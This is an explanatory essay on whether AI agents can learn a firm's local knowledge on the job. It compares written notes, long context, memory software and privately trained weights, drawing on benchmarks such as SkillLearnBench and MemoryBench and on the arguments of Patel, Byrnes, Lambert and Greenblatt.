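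An agent can also ask its colleagues. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated internships. Each task required facts the agent wasn't given, such as a password or a spoken instruction, so it had to search files or question simulated staff. GLM-5 did best and completed 45% of tasks, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed 23%. Newer models would probably do better. The scores also measure only how agents cope with an unfamiliar office, which is just the start of the claims handler's three months.

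### Why sceptics think notes are not enough

In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play. However carefully the teacher revises them, no beginner will play well on the first attempt. Patel thinks that an agent leaving notes for its next session is much like this teacher, and that many workplace skills are like playing the saxophone.

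He also describes a more ordinary problem with using a model to write essays. Its suggestions become useful after about four paragraphs of corrections, but the model loses that understanding when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements that he and the agent had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for them. A better summary would have prevented that. The saxophone is a harder case for notes because no summary would train a beginner's lips and fingers.

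*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* distinguishes a model of the world from knowledge of its present state. Every month, a developer could add successful coding sessions to the training of a new version. That version would understand programming better, but it would not know what had happened in any one project. At the broker, this is the difference between knowing how insurance claims work and knowing that one client's claim is waiting for a surveyor.

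More frequent releases would do little to close that gap. With the 62-day average delay estimated earlier for OpenAI's flagships, the surveyor's report would have arrived long before new weights. People don't rely only on memory for such facts either, and the claims handler looks them up in the case file. Retrieval is therefore often the right tool for current facts. It works less well for something like a client's growing impatience, which is spread over dozens of messages and not stated in any single document.

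Steven Byrnes goes further and claims that a context window could never carry a whole new field of science. He imagines training a model on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window. His argument has four steps:

1. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes its context through a fixed number of layers.
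2. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which makes no sense to someone who has never met a matrix.
3. If none of these ideas is in the weights, the model has to work its way up to the difficult ones within a single pass through its layers.
4. Writing notes doesn't help, because the next pass uses the same weights and finds the notes as baffling as the textbooks.

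A student with the same books might need months, but her brain would change as she read, so each chapter would prepare her for the next. Byrnes thinks private code bases pose a similar problem when they are full of quirks that depend on one another and appear nowhere on the internet.

The fourth step is the weak point in Byrnes's argument. A model might learn to write explanations that its own early layers can use, so later passes could start from a conclusion instead of rebuilding it. Nobody has tested this by training a model on data that excludes linear algebra. Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies to only some local knowledge. The broker's unwritten rules are mostly short and unconnected, and a model that already understands offices can follow them as soon as somebody tells it what they are.

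### The case for context, scale and better notes

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He expects language models to keep learning, but not the way people do, and he sees no reason they should. He compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aircraft into a Boeing 737. He thinks larger systems with more context will eventually become indistinguishable from human learners, without any special method.

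At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads about a million words, or roughly 1.4 million tokens, in three months of work (65 eight-hour days). A context window of one million tokens would hold most of those words but leave no room for work. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year and that leading models are getting much better at using them. At a tenth of that rate, a one-million-token window would grow to three million tokens in a year, enough for about six months of the job. However, Epoch AI warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

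Ryan Greenblatt accepts that models learn worse on the job than people do, but thinks the difference is one of degree. In a comment on the essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could do the same. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning from each example, but they are improving at both. He adds that agents often fail at useful tasks because they are confused or make poor decisions, not because they learn poorly on the job.

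Advocates of better notes propose to train models to write them. After finishing a task, a model would write notes for a fresh copy, which would then attempt other tasks. The reward would cover both copies:

reward = score on the first task + scores of the later copy − penalty for the length of the notes

Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but some would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The length penalty matters because notes fill the context window. If an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it will fill half of a one-million-token window in 50 working days. That is ten weeks, about the time between flagship releases. Each new version could then condense the notes it inherited. The scheme is a sketch without experimental results. If it works, a developer could use practice tasks from anywhere to improve how every copy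 learns the lessons of its own workplace, without seeing any customer's data.

### Notes put to the test

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to Patel's saxophone school in *SkillLearnBench*. They gave a model one example of a task and had it write a "skill", a document of instructions for that kind of task. Another agent, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the document on several versions of the task. The 20 tasks, with 100 versions in all, included filling in court forms, planning schedules and fixing security faults. Six models from Anthropic and Google wrote the skills, using four methods.

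| Instructions given to the agent | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written in one pass | 30.4% |
| Revised once after the writer tried the task | 31.1% |
| Revised with hints from a teacher | 27.5% |
| Written by a structured procedure with checks | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

The best single combination of model and method reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between having no instructions and having human ones. On these tasks, written instructions could convey most of what an agent needed, but the models were poor at writing them. Notes therefore look more useful here than the saxophone example suggests. However, the researchers kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without instructions and had completed at least once with human ones, so a skill that nobody could put into words would have been excluded.

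Instructions helped most where the work followed a clear routine. In office tasks such as offer letters and court forms, agents solved 0% of tasks without instructions, 54% with the self-revised versions and 76% with human ones. But a rigid procedure can be worse than none when the next case differs from the first. In a category that included sorting messy files, the self-revised versions reduced success from 17% to 4%.

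Repeated revision also worked only with outside help. Zhong and colleagues extended two of the methods to four rounds on the office tasks. When the model revised its instructions alone, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. Accuracy rose steadily through the fourth round when the model had a teacher who had seen the human instructions. A supervisor who corrects an agent's notes may help more than many more attempts by the agent.

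More examples did not help either. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote instructions for the office tasks in one pass, accuracy was 57% after one example, 23% after three and 28% after five. The researchers suspect that a model given several examples writes broader advice and leaves out the details that made the instructions useful. These percentages come from only three tasks, with 17 versions in total, so they suggest a possible problem but don't establish its size.

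Notes may also add little to a plain record of what happened. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields, with feedback after every task. In law, finance and healthcare, it compared three arrangements for two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that started each task afresh scored 0.47 out of 1 on average. Agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context scored 0.58, and so did agents that also maintained a library of skills.

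Experience therefore helped, and most of the benefit came without anyone summarizing that experience as lessons. The gains were very uneven. Working through the tasks in sequence raised GPT-5.3-Codex's healthcare score from 0.38 to 0.62 but its office score only from 0.73 to 0.74. Most of these tasks came from public tests, and an evaluator marked every answer, whereas the broker's agent would have to learn one firm's habits from colleagues who comment only occasionally.

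*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested software that manages an agent's memory. It used tasks from 11 public collections, and a language model played users who commented on the answers. Each system could store those comments before attempting new tasks. All the systems used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | General | Academic | Legal |
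|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.652 | 0.715 | 0.464 |
| Search of whole past sessions by meaning | 0.658 | 0.719 | 0.481 |
| Search of single past messages by keyword | 0.572 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| A-Mem | 0.624 | 0.711 | 0.468 |
| Mem0 | Too slow to test | 0.697 | 0.445 |
| MemoryOS | 0.589 | 0.621 | 0.429 |

The last three are purpose-built memory systems, and in each column at least one form of ordinary search beat all of them. Even the best search barely improved on having no memory, except in law. Ai and colleagues suggest that the memory systems treat users' comments as facts to look up, though they are advice on how to do the next task. A stronger model might make better use of the same comments, so these results are better evidence about memory software in 2025 than about leading agents in late 2026.

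Changing weights has an advantage when an agent moves between kinds of work. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its accuracy on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain vanished after training on biology. The only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three areas changed the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier answers.

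A firm could avoid some of that loss by keeping separate instructions for each kind of work. Collecting 500 examples would be harder. An agent that handles ten tasks a day completes 650 in three months, so only its most common kind of task could supply that many.

All these experiments also give agents a tidier workplace than a real one. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares the usual test to a job interview, in which someone has already selected the relevant files. It rebuilds a pharmaceutical company from donated records to measure how scores change when an agent has to work among the company's own documents, as a particular employee on a particular date.

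### A separate set of weights for each customer

If notes aren't enough, a developer could train a private copy of the model on one firm's work. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of Engram, a start-up, describe models that are always training, and argue that a poor understanding of a particular job or company now limits models more than a lack of raw intelligence does. But neither Engram nor any larger developer appears to have published a controlled comparison, in a working firm, between a model trained for one customer and a model given good notes.

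Experiments on small models suggest a private copy might learn a firm's rules only superficially. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes writing 20 facts into Qwen3 models one after another. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it. Training on varied examples of the fact helped more than repeating it. An agent with this weakness might quote the broker's new refund rule correctly but ignore it when settling a claim.

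Serving private weights is also expensive. To produce each token, a processor has to fetch the weights from memory, and it can use the same fetch for many conversations at once. Roughly:

time per step ≈ the larger of (time to fetch the weights) and (number of conversations × time to calculate one token)

When a processor handles few conversations, it spends most of its time fetching the model's weights, and each customer pays for a larger share of that time. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to use its processors fully. If every employee kept one agent busy all day, a firm would need 2,400 staff to have that many conversations, and the broker has 40. Patel estimates that serving a single user is at least 100 times less efficient than running at full use. The loss is smaller than 2,400-fold partly because DeepSeek V3 uses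 only some of its weights for each token, so the processor fetches fewer weights for one conversation.

A cheaper option is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the shared weights. If a layer holds a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, an adapter can replace a full set of changes with two thin grids of 8,000 by 16:

2 × 8,000 × 16 = 256,000 numbers, against 64 million

The adapter is 0.4% the size of the layer, so one machine can fetch the shared weights once and apply a different adapter for each customer. Patel's cost problem arises only if a firm's lessons require changes too large for an adapter, and nobody has shown how often that happens.

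Either kind of private training ties the firm to one version of the model. An adapter adjusts particular weights, so it is little use once the developer replaces them. With a new flagship every ten weeks, a firm that needed 12 weeks to fill a batch, like the Cursor customer in the earlier example, would still be waiting for its first private update when the next model came out. The firm could stay on the old version and miss the general improvements, or pay to repeat its training on the new one from saved data. Written notes don't have this problem, because the firm can give them to a new model on the day it is released.

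Notes also make it easier to change suppliers. Patel expects that once models improve through working with a customer, leaving a supplier will be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. He thinks suppliers could then charge much higher prices. A firm that keeps its lessons in ordinary documents can give them to another supplier's model, although that model may not use them as well.

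### How much of a job is local

Nobody has measured what share of the lessons in a job are general enough for a fleet to pool and what share are local, and published opinions differ widely. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel guesses that if AI progress stopped, existing methods would eliminate less than 25% of white-collar employment, even with more data on each task, because models could not build up context in a firm. He quotes Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, who expects that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Bricken's forecast makes sense only if most of what matters at work is general or fits easily into a prompt. But neither man estimates the share of local lessons directly, and jobs can survive or disappear for many other reasons.

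The split between general and local experience could be measured by comparing complete beginners with newcomers like the claims handler, who knew her trade but not the firm. Suppose a beginner manages 10% of an established colleague's work in the first week, and an experienced newcomer manages 60%. General experience would then account for 50 of the 90 percentage points between beginner and colleague, and local experience for the other 40. These figures are invented, and the split would differ between a call centre with a script and a family firm that runs on personal relationships. The wartime shipyards suggest that both kinds of experience matter, since yards that opened late had a head start but then seemed to learn mainly from their own work.

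A firm could run a similar test on agents by giving the same month of real work to a fresh agent, one with three months of its own notes, one with staff-corrected notes, and one with privately trained weights. The gap between the fresh agent and an established employee would show how much was left to learn after pooling. The other agents' results would show how much of that gap each method could close. *SkillLearnBench* makes part of this comparison, but on tasks that people had already explained in writing.

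Until someone runs such a test, the evidence best supports dividing lessons by kind, not by percentage. Pooling can supply knowledge of insurance law, spreadsheets and the usual course of a claim, since thousands of firms need it. The agent still has to get the broker's client preferences and the state of today's cases from files, notes and colleagues. Other skills, such as judging when a particular client is about to leave, have a general part that comes from many firms and a specific part that comes from months with one client. These skills are the most likely office equivalents of the saxophone, and none of the tests of notes and memory described here measured them.
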